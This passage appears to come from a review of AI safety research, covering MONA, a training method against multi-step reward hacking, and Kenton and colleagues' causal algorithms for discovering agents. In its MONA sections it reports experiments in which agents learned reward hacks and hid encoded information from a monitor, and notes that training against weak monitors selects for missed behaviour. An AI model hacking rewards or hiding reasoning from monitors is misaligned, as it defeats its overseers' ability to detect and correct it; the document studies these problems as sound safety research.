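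MONA also cannot protect an overseer who is good at predicting whether a plan will succeed but bad at seeing how. Filan pointed out that an overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff of a hack won't approve the preparation for it, and neither will one who understands the hack. But suppose an agent proposes to hand its task to a company or a program that is very good at meeting targets. The overseer may correctly expect the target to be met and approve, without realizing that the company will do something terrible to meet it. Lindner agreed that the approval would then reintroduce the outcome reward. He thought such cases less likely than the other two, but had no general way to avoid them.

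The agent may also have goals that its training never rewarded. It could then choose actions that commit its future self to those goals, even though MONA gives it no incentive to do so. This concern comes largely from Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*.

Using MONA usually lowers performance somewhat, as measured by the reward. *MONA* proves that an agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action is the reward that the expert would go on to earn after it. The agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over next, and doing this at every step cannot make it worse than the expert. The paper also proves that MONA can match the best possible policy if the approval comes from that policy. But both results measure success by the reward the agent receives. If that reward is flawed, the best possible policy may be a hack, and an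 agent trained on approval derived from that policy would learn the hack.

It is unclear how much MONA would reduce performance in practice. The researchers think a MONA agent would have struggled to learn AlphaGo's 37th move, because an overseer would not have seen its value in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, since commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea but did not expect DeepMind to pay for it.

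### Advice and follow-up work

The researchers advise against using MONA on current systems. They argued in early 2025 that reward hacking still did limited harm and that developers could usually find and fix it, so better monitoring should come first. They make an exception for a developer who cannot tolerate even rare, disguised violations of some safety property and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor selects for the behaviour that the monitor misses. Based on their loan experiment, they also recommend that anyone who includes a monitor's score in the reward avoid optimising over the full episode unless they can tolerate hidden encoding.

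Lindner told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, is "kind of MONA already" because it typically optimises one response at a time. MONA would make more difference for an agent that works on a task all day. The agent's developers might let it work for an hour and then ask an overseer whether its approach was good, instead of scoring the finished result.

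The researchers had hoped to test MONA in more realistic settings. They started with more complex coding tasks and multi-agent tasks, but training language models over many steps was hard at the time, with or without MONA. In one abandoned experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The published experiments are therefore ones in which the researchers could produce a hack and see it clearly.

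In the online discussion of *MONA*'s announcement, a reader asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. A co-author who works at such a company declined to speculate in public, but noted that MONA would often lower the reward and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent at that point. According to the same discussion, the core team had moved on to other work. The researchers did not report using MONA on any deployed model.

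In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, returned to the grid with the camera to find out what happens when the approval comes from a learned model instead of an exact calculation. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
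|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data the DeepMind team released, so they confirm the team's findings but are not an independent replication of the training. The last row comes from Heath's own run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath ran most of his configurations only once, and he points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. His result shows that the learned approval was too weak, or the training too short, to teach the task, but not whether hacking would return in a more capable agent.

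### Where the idea came from

MONA arguably descends from causal influence diagrams. Farquhar is the first author of both *MONA* and the paper on path-specific objectives, and both methods remove a path from the agent's action to its reward. *MONA* uses the definition and the path test from *Agent Incentives*, and describes that paper's fix for the recommender as a special case of its own method. Its acknowledgements thank Tom Everitt for conversations about applying the framework.

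But *MONA* describes those conversations as being about applying the diagrams to the researchers' work, which is consistent with the method already existing. The paper also suggests that diagram-based analysis led to decoupled approval, which would give the diagrams an indirect role. That is hard to reconcile with the decoupled approval paper, which credits Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents instead.

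The most direct evidence is a comment by one of the authors under the announcement of *MONA*. A reader had noticed that MONA looked the same as process-based supervision, an idea he had heard about from someone who probably got it from Christiano. The author agreed. He was fairly sure he had got the idea from Christiano, in person or through his blog posts, and also from Jonathan Uesato, who he thought had got it from Christiano too. The other authors, he wrote, had got it from him or Uesato, and this would include Farquhar.

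Lindner's account is similar. He told Filan that the project began as a study of *process supervision*, giving feedback on how a system works instead of only on its results. Some people had used the term for exactly what MONA does, while others used it for training that scores each step but still optimises the total, as with the ordinary agents in the coding and loan experiments. The team spent the early part of the project sorting out this confusion. Lindner named several sources, including Christiano's proposal, Uesato's work on process supervision and decoupled approval, and the debate about myopia around the time of Ngo's essay, but he did not mention influence diagrams.

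Christiano published his proposal in 2014, five years before the first paper on causal influence diagrams in AI safety. It already contained the central idea of an agent that takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly. Researchers could therefore have developed MONA from it without drawing a diagram, and the authors' recollections suggest that they did.

Farquhar may still have drawn on his earlier work. MONA's rule that approval must not depend on real outcomes resembles the rule that the baseline in a path-specific objective must not depend on the agent's action. However, the researchers don't describe the diagrams as the source of MONA's rule, and they could also have reached it by thinking about how ordinary reinforcement learning uses outcomes. On the available evidence, MONA is an experimental use of approval-based training, and the diagrams in the paper are explanatory.

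## How can an agent be found from causal experiments?

In all the work described so far, somebody drew the causal influence diagram by hand before applying the path test, so a mistake in the diagram may make the test's result wrong. Kenton and colleagues wanted to derive the diagram from experiments instead, by changing how a system's environment works and checking which parts of the system adapt. They discuss two cases in which a reasonable-looking diagram causes the path test to miss an important influence.

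### Two recommenders with the same diagram

The first case is Everitt and colleagues' proposed fix for the recommender, which is to reward it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The path test finds no instrumental control incentive over the opinions that the posts influence. But that result is correct only if the predictions are about the original user, which the diagram doesn't show.

Two very different systems therefore fit the diagram. One predicts how users would click if their opinions never changed. The other learns to predict clicks from logs of past users, whose opinions shifted as they read. To see the difference, suppose the news app's designers reward it for today's click plus a prediction of tomorrow's.

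| Basis for predicting tomorrow's click | Neutral article | Extreme article | Article shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose opinions stay moderate | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 | Neutral |
| Logs of past users | 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 | 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32 | Extreme |
| Logs, if extreme articles hardened opinions no more often than neutral ones | 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 | 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 | Neutral |

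When its predictions come from logs, the app still favours the article that hardens opinions. If users responded differently to extreme articles, the logs would change, which would change the predictions and therefore the app's choice. The first kind of app would show the neutral article either way.

Kenton and colleagues note that designers commonly train such models on past user data. Because one graph can lead to opposite conclusions, they write, the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and on the papers that apply it, including those on reward tampering, overrides and path-specific objectives. Everitt co-wrote all three of those papers as well as the criticism.

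### The actor and the critic

Paul Christiano raised the second case in private correspondence in 2019. It concerns actor-critic training, a common form of reinforcement learning that divides the learner into two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action using those estimates.

In a single-step version, Q is the critic's list of estimates, A is the action, S is the resulting state and R is the reward. The actor maximises Y = Q(A), the estimate for the action it picks. The critic maximises W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when that estimate equals the reward.

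A modeller might treat the actor as machinery and the critic as the only agent. In the resulting diagram, the critic's estimates affect Y, which affects W. The state and the reward also affect W, but neither lies on a path from the critic's estimates to W, so the path test shows no instrumental control incentive over either.

This conclusion is clearly wrong, because the purpose of an actor-critic system is to choose actions that bring about rewarding states. This is hard to see in the diagram because the actor and critic appear separately. The critic's target depends on the reward, but the critic doesn't choose actions. The actor does, and it chooses them only to score well on the critic's estimates.

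### Defining an agent by how it adapts

Neither diagram shows how one part of the system adapts to changes in another. Kenton and his co-authors define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

*Discovering Agents* builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The firm is therefore an agent and the rock is not, even though the firm's price and the rock's size are both well suited to the results they produce.

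In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues defined a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more compactly by assuming that it pursues a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it could count a rock as an agent. The definition also works poorly for very simple choices. If a system only ever goes left or right, its behaviour already has a very short description, and assuming a goal can't make it shorter.

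Under the causal definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

In most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the policy is frozen once training ends. It won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining in the changed world would produce a different policy. The training process does the adapting, so it is the agent in this sense, and testing for it may mean retraining the system after each change.

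Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. In the online discussion of one of their posts, Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents without the help of the process that made them. He thought humans would qualify, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite.

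### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this kind of adaptation. It can show that a mouse's choice affects where the mouse ends up, but not that the mouse would choose differently on slippery ice. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule by which the ordinary variable responds to its causes. They call the result a *mechanised* graph.

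The main example is a mouse in the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right (D), ends up in a new position (X) and either gets cheese or doesn't (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

The ordinary arrows run from D to X and from X to U. The mechanism variables, written with a tilde, are the mouse's decision rule (D̃), the slipperiness p (X̃) and the cheese probability q (Ũ). Each has an arrow to the corresponding ordinary variable. The mechanised graph also has arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃, because the mouse's decision rule depends on how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be.

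These arrows run from the consequences of the decision back to the rule that governs it. The mouse learns about the ice and the cheese from earlier attempts, so the arrows don't imply that anything travels backwards in time. Kenton and colleagues show how to derive such arrows using the example of a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a payout. In the second round, the program's choice rule depends on its first choice and payout, and that payout depended on the payout rule. Removing the first round's choice and payout from the graph leaves a direct arrow from the payout rule to the choice rule. The modeller then merges the two rounds into one.

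An experimenter can intervene in two ways. Changing the ice for every attempt gives the mouse time to adapt, so it intervenes on a mechanism. Moving the mouse by hand in a single attempt, after it has finished learning, intervenes on an ordinary variable and leaves the mouse's decision rule unchanged.

Causal modellers often assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in every country, even though countries differ in altitude. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule, which changes when the mechanisms that matter to the decision change. The assumption may therefore be a poor one for sociological data, or for data from a reinforcement learning system during training.

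Distinguishing variables from mechanisms also clears up a confusing point in Langlois and Everitt's study of overrides. They drew the agent's policy as an ordinary decision node with an arrow from the override, as if the agent could see the override before acting. In the mechanised graph, the arrow instead runs from the override's mechanism to the agent's decision rule, which shows that the agent adapts to the practice of overriding without observing any particular override in advance.

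### Algorithm 1: from experiments to a mechanised graph

Algorithm 1 takes the results of interventions and returns a mechanised graph. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, including the mechanisms, and sets the first variable to two different values. If the distribution of the second variable changes, the algorithm draws an arrow. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 possible arrows to test.

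The table gives the mouse's chance of getting the cheese under different settings of p and q.

| Goes the way it chose (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
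| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

In the first row, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Changing the cheese probability q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes left the better choice. If the mouse changes its rule in response, the algorithm draws an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 while q stays at 0.9 also makes left better, because the mouse now usually slips to the opposite side. If the mouse changes its rule in this case, the algorithm draws an arrow from X̃ to D̃.

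If an experimenter flips both the ice and the cheese at once, right is the best choice again, and the experimenter might conclude that the mouse adapts to neither. Small changes can also mislead. If p fell only to 0.6, choosing right would still succeed with probability 0.58, so the mouse would have no reason to switch. The algorithm therefore has to compare many settings, not just one pair.

The arrows so far show that the mouse adapts to the ice and to the cheese, but not which one it cares about for its own sake. To find this out, the algorithm labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it passes two tests:

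1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter stops W from affecting anything downstream.
2. Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ after the experimenter stops V from affecting anything downstream.

The first test separates goals from means. The mouse's position affects only whether it gets the cheese, and setting q to 0.5 breaks that link by making the cheese equally likely on either side. The ice then makes no difference to the mouse's chances, so the mouse stops adapting to it. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ is therefore not terminal. The arrow from Ũ passes the first test because nothing in the graph lies downstream of getting the cheese.

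The second test checks whether a variable adapts because of its effects. Setting p to 0.5 makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. Neither choice then makes the mouse more likely to get the cheese, so it stops adapting to the cheese's location. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both tests and is terminal.

The recommender trained on logs shows why the second test is needed. Its click model changes when users respond to posts differently, so an arrow runs from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. That arrow fails the second test because the click model changes even though the predicted clicks have no effects within the graph. The algorithm therefore does not incorrectly label the predicted clicks as a decision.

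### Algorithms 2 and 3: from a mechanised graph to a diagram and back

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to find the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism and a utility if one leads out of it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities whose mechanisms are connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm then removes the mechanisms, leaving what Kenton and colleagues call a game graph, a causal influence diagram that may contain several agents.

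For the mouse, the only terminal arrow runs from Ũ to D̃. The algorithm therefore labels the choice of direction a decision and getting the cheese a utility, assigns both to one agent, and treats the mouse's position as a chance variable. If a system has no arrows between mechanisms, the algorithm finds no agent and returns an ordinary causal graph.

Algorithm 3 works in the other direction. It takes a game graph, adds the mechanism variables and draws an arrow to each decision rule from every mechanism that could affect which rule is best.

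### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Causal paths from its decisions to its utilities link them into a single group, and no two agents' groups overlap.
2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, every agent takes the change into account and chooses optimally in every situation, given what the other agents do.
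3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function of its direct causes.

The mouse example shows why the third assumption matters. When p is 0.5, both choices are equally good. If the mouse switched between them for no reason just as the experimenter moved the cheese, it would seem to be adapting to the cheese's new position.

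The main step of the proof uses the second and fifth assumptions. Given a decision and a utility at the end of a path, the experimenter sets the mechanisms along the path to copy the decision's value, so that one choice gives the agent a utility of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent picks the first choice, then switches when the experimenter reverses the rule for the utility, which reveals the arrow. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, every choice is equally good, so the agent stops responding and the arrow counts as terminal.

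Theorem 1 guarantees that the algorithms correctly identify the arrows, the decisions, the utilities, and which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. It assumes exact knowledge of how every variable behaves under every intervention. In the mouse example, measuring a decision rule exactly would require infinitely many attempts.

Under weaker conditions, Algorithm 2 still finds a decision but may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The graph must include either a utility that the decision affects or a variable on the path from the decision to that utility, and the included variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change.

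Kenton and colleagues treat the first assumption as the most restrictive and give two examples that break it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot share a utility, so the algorithms identify the decisions but assign them all to a single agent. In the second example, one agent's decision affects only the other agent's utility, so no path leads from its decision to its own utility. The algorithms classify both of these variables as chance variables, and the agent disappears from the diagram.

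For trained neural networks, the second assumption may be harder to satisfy than the first. It requires optimal choices after every possible change, but training often produces policies that are only fairly good. If a network fails to adapt because it has learned badly, the algorithms may miss an arrow that would appear with better training.

### The choice of variables

The theorem also takes the list of variables as given. Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate the effect of the choice of variables. In their example, someone draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not.

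| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three results make sense. A designer chooses a blueprint to get correct readings, but we could also reasonably say that somebody chose this kind of thermometer to get correct readings, or chose the blueprint to get this kind of thermometer. The algorithms therefore identify decisions and utilities only relative to a list of variables, and they don't produce the list.

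Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that represent things the modeller is concerned about. It should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition. A user's political opinions, for example, are clearly relevant to a recommender, but it is hard to say exactly how an experimenter would set them, and harder to say how one would change the rule by which they form.

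### The recommender and the actor-critic system again

In the mechanised graph of the recommender trained on logs, a path runs from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks and then to the recommender's decision rule. The system adapts to how its posts change people, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as influencing them in a goal-directed way. If the click model instead represents the user's original tastes, the first arrow on this path is missing.

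The final diagram does not show this difference. Algorithm 2 keeps the ordinary arrows and discards those between mechanisms, so it returns the same game graph for both recommenders, and that graph could again mislead a reader who sees nothing else. To avoid this, Kenton and colleagues trust the path test only if no arrow leads into the mechanism of any non-decision variable. The recommender trained on logs fails this condition because its click model adapts to its users. Kenton and colleagues leave a path test that can handle such arrows to future work.

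A path between mechanisms also doesn't show whether the influence is harmful. Even a recommender designed to keep opinions from hardening would have to adapt to how posts affect people.

Suppose one action in the actor-critic system earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. If the critic gets enough experience with both actions, it learns the estimates 1 and 0, and the actor picks the first action. If the experimenter swaps the results of the two actions and retrains the actor and critic, the estimates reverse and the actor switches. But if the experimenter swaps the results while holding the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps choosing the first action.

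The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule. Algorithm 2 finds two agents, an actor with utility Y and a critic with utility W. The earlier diagram incorrectly showed the actor's action as a chance variable.

The instrumental control incentive is defined for a single agent, so identifying two agents, the actor and the critic, doesn't settle what the system has an incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues write that a version for several agents should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. For now, the modeller can use a less detailed diagram that leaves out the critic and shows one agent whose action affects the state and the reward. The path test then finds the expected incentive to influence both.

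A reader of the announcement by Kenton and colleagues disagreed with both analyses. The reader thought the recommender's diagram already mixed the two levels, because the model of the user is itself a mechanism variable. For the actor-critic system, the reader preferred a single agent, with the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind its actions, which is close to the less detailed diagram in the paper. In the same discussion, Kenton said he expected merging variables would not change whether the algorithms find any agents but could change how many they find, though he had no results to support this.

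Kenton and colleagues worked through all of these examples on paper, without training a recommender, an actor or a critic, or collecting any data. They started from systems whose structure they already knew, reasoned about how an optimal agent would respond to each change, and wrote down the graph that the algorithms would produce. The examples count as explanatory use because they explain why two diagrams were misleading, but they don't show whether the algorithms can find an agent that nobody has already identified.

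## Has agent discovery been run on a trained system?

Nobody appears to have run Kenton and colleagues' algorithms on a neural network, a reinforcement learning agent or a language model. Three arXiv searches (one with no date limit, one from 2023 onwards and one from mid-2024 onwards) and one web search for code or experiments had found no examples by late 2026. They did not cover every paper that cites *Discovering Agents*, so they could have missed a small implementation.

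*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls the *Discovering Agents* algorithm "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice". Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues) was more hopeful, saying that researchers could apply the experiments to real systems and that the algorithms might lead to automatic diagrams where experiments are cheap, as in software simulations. A later version of the abstract, Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, claims a little less, describing a way to discover "the presence of agents", given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

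### The nearest experiments

Causal experiments on artificial agents predate the agent discovery algorithms. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) works through six questions an analyst might ask about an agent and argues that observation alone cannot answer any of them. In each case, though, the analyst already knows which system is the agent.

MacDermott and his co-authors replaced the algorithm with a measure that they could run. It scores how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, and random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went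 towards the cheese would score 0.69. (So would one that always ran away from it, because the measure ignores the sign.)

The researchers tested this on a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff to avoid and a wind that sometimes blows the agent off course. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for goal-directedness with respect to the grid's reward, and one that acted at random half the time scored 0.2. In a second test, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 16.8 when it was three squares long, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The experiments used a neural network only to represent candidate goals when the researchers treated the reward as unknown.

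The measure also omits the central idea of agent discovery, which is to test whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. MacDermott and colleagues call this its main drawback. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in one early move takes them to different parts of the grid. The researchers suggest that interventions might distinguish real goals from accidental ones, but leave that to future work.

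The closest thing to working agent discovery code is a hobby-scale project that uses a different method. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* simulates several simple controllers in a shared environment, records all their variables without labels, and tries to identify which variables belong to which controller. It groups variables that carry information about each other, then checks whether each group has a boundary of inputs and outputs that screens its internal variables from everything else. The method merged controllers that shared resources into one agent. It did the same with identical controllers that acted in sync, such as solar panels responding to the same sunlight. Zarncke describes Kenton and colleagues' interventions as promising but outside the scope of his work, and says his method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

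### The cost of the experiments

The first step of Algorithm 1 looks for an arrow between every ordered pair of variables, and repeats the comparison for every setting of all the other variables. If there are N variables and each has two possible values, the step needs up to

N(N − 1) · 2^(N−2)

comparisons between distributions.

| Variables, including mechanisms | Ordered pairs | Settings of the other variables | Comparisons, at most |
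|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 16 | 480 |
| 10 | 90 | 256 | 23,040 |
| 20 | 380 | 262,144 | about 100 million |

The algorithm stops searching for an arrow once it finds a difference. Ruling out an arrow takes the most checks, because the algorithm has to go through every setting.

For a trained system, the number of training runs probably matters more than the number of comparisons. Suppose the 20 variables are ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanisms, and training changes only one mechanism, the agent's decision rule. Experimenters can set the ordinary variables after training, so they need a new run only for each combination of settings of the other nine mechanisms. Two settings per mechanism would take 2⁹ = 512 runs. But two settings are too few to tell goals from means (the icy-floor example needed three), and three would take 3⁹ = 19,683 runs. If each run took one hour on one computer,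 512 runs would take about three weeks and 19,683 would take more than two years.

This is therefore feasible for a gridworld agent, especially with fewer variables, but not for a model that takes weeks to train. Noisy training would require even more runs, because one run per setting would not show whether a change in the policy came from the intervention or from chance.

In the forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' announcement, a reader said that the computation required would make adoption harder. Kenton replied that he hadn't considered the matter in great detail, but thought the running time would grow as the square of the number of variables. That is roughly the number of ordered pairs of variables, but the estimate leaves out the settings of the other variables, which the paper's procedure goes through for each pair.

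He also suggested two ways to save time. One was to use faster methods of causal discovery, which the paper mentions in a footnote, with the warning that they usually gain speed by making more assumptions. The other was to merge variables so that there are fewer of them. But merging 20 two-valued variables in pairs gives ten variables with four values each, and comparing every pair of values in every setting still takes about 35 million comparisons. Merging saves a lot of time only if the merged variables discard detail, and that detail may be what reveals an agent. Nobody seems to have tested either suggestion.

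### Which variables are mechanisms?

Ryan Carey raised a more basic problem in the same discussion. The definition works well on a graph whose variables are already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but a physical system has no such labels. To apply the definition to a physical system, somebody has to decide what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of what the system's actions do. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. In his view, the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

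Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division but thought the division arises naturally when a situation repeats, as in the paper's two-round example. He said that a reflex gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, and he gave the same answer about the ant.

His answer works if the situation has clear rounds and the system learns only between them. It is less convincing for a person, who can change policy mid-round after a single surprise, as another reader pointed out. By 2024 Everitt had co-authored a paper with MacDermott and others that includes a version of Carey's objection. They write that *Discovering Agents* leaves open what makes a variable a mechanism, and they show the consequence with their mouse example. The algorithm finds no agent if the modeller draws the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable, but it finds one if the modeller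 redraws the same situation with mechanism variables.

Everitt wrote that "whether there are practical causal inference algorithms or not is almost irrelevant", because the main value of the work was to clarify concepts. When a reader objected that the paper keeps referring to empirical data and real systems, he conceded that he had put this slightly too strongly. He thought it mattered that one could run the experiment in principle, because this gives the concept of an agent a definite meaning. He did not think an algorithm could yet list all the agents in an environment.

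A later reader who admired the paper listed the problems that would have to be solved before the method could be used on real systems. The first on the list was that the theory leaves out learning. It assumes that when a mechanism changes, every agent switches to its new best policy at once. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by measuring a policy only after learning has settled, but that doesn't help with a system that never stops learning.

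The next difficulties were Carey's problem of dividing the variables and then choosing the variables themselves. The paper's examples start with variables such as "the mouse's choice", which already largely identify the agent. The reader imagined a Minecraft world recorded as a lattice of blocks, each with a location and a colour. Because players move around, no block is a player, and the reader guessed that the algorithm would label everything an agent. Someone would first have to find more abstract variables, and then a way to change them in the actual game. Zarncke had the same difficulty with moving agents and suggests looking for properties that stay constant as an agent moves.

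The remaining objections were that the algorithms classify a system only as an agent or not, without degrees, that it isn't obvious how they would handle agents made up of smaller agents, that causal discovery tends to fail on noisy data with many variables, and that the proof of correctness needs unrealistic assumptions. The reader thought some of these assumptions could be relaxed.

The 2024 measure addresses two of these points, because it gives a score instead of a verdict and needs no mechanism variables. It doesn't solve the problem of choosing variables. MacDermott et al. warn that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative.

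### Frozen policies and prompts

The definition of an agent is awkward for testing a finished model, because it generally counts the training process as an agent but not the frozen policy that training produces. The frozen policy is what will act on the world, and training may be over by the time a safety team examines it. One reader found it strange to call a system together with its history an agent, since most people think of agents as physical things.

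Kenton and colleagues accept that this may seem inconvenient, but defend it as a way to detect goal-directed behaviour. Retraining a recommender in a world where posts affect opinions differently would show whether it had learned to exploit that effect during training, which is also useful to know about the frozen recommender, but not whether the frozen recommender could find new ways to exploit people after release.

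The later reader raised three cases: a policy that always goes left, a policy that goes wherever it detects the cheese, and a language model with fixed weights that detects a change in a simulated world and reasons about what to do. Here the three cases are applied to the icy floor example, where the language model is given a description of the floor before it moves.

| Frozen system | The cheese moves to the other side | The floor now usually sends the mouse the wrong way |
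|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | Still goes left | Still goes left |
| Goes towards the cheese it sees | Goes to the new side | Still heads for the cheese, and usually misses it |
| Language model that reasons correctly | Goes to the new side | Heads away from the cheese, and usually gets it |

The reader wanted to call the second system an agent. On a strict reading of the definition it isn't one, because "go towards the cheese" is the same decision rule whichever side the cheese is on. Changing the floor shows this, because the system keeps following the rule even though it is now a bad one.

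The result for the language model depends on whether the modeller treats the description of the floor as an input to the policy or as something that sets the policy. If it is an input, the decision rule is the whole function from prompts to moves. The weights fix that function, so it never changes and the model is not an agent. If the decision rule is how the model moves after reading the description, the rule reverses when the floor does, and the model passes this part of the test even though its weights are the same.

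The second reading seems fairer. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences, and they note that natural language is an easy way to tell them. A language model that adapts when told the same thing should presumably count as an agent too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes a set-up in which the agent is told which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) offers some evidence that models can transfer goal-directed behaviour to new causal structures, though only small ones without loops.

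A changed answer would not be enough to pass, because the model might just associate the word "slippery" with the opposite direction. The experimenter would also have to tell the model that its choice no longer affects where the mouse ends up, and check that it then stops adapting to the cheese. This check could still go wrong, because a language model may vary its answers at random when nothing depends on them, and the proof assumes that agents don't. A pass would also cover only changes that somebody describes to the model, which might fail to notice an undescribed change in its surroundings.

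Some researchers would require more than adaptation to call a system an agent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and states that no known experiment independently establishes this from a model's deceptive behaviour. If the prompt asks the model to get the cheese, the objective may come entirely from the prompt. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not depend on where an objective came from, so a model could meet it and still fail this stricter one.

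Using prompts would at least avoid retraining. The 19,683 settings in the earlier calculation would become 19,683 prompts, or a multiple of that to average out random variation, which is feasible for an ordinary evaluation of a language model. The experimenter would still have to choose the variables and decide what counts as the policy.

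## Have the causal definitions been used to test or guide language models?

Researchers have applied several of the causal definitions to language models, but each test used much less of the theory than the definition behind it. Testing for intention takes one extra sentence in a prompt, and the measure of goal-directedness that researchers eventually ran on language models involves no causal diagram. In Causal Influence Prompting, a language model draws a diagram of its task, but nobody runs the path test on that diagram. Most of the tested models were already publicly available, and no laboratory is known to have run any of these tests on a model before releasing it.

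### Intention

An instrumental control incentive shows that an agent's influence on a variable matters to its utility, not that the agent acts for the sake of that influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this stronger idea by saying that an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also led to the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

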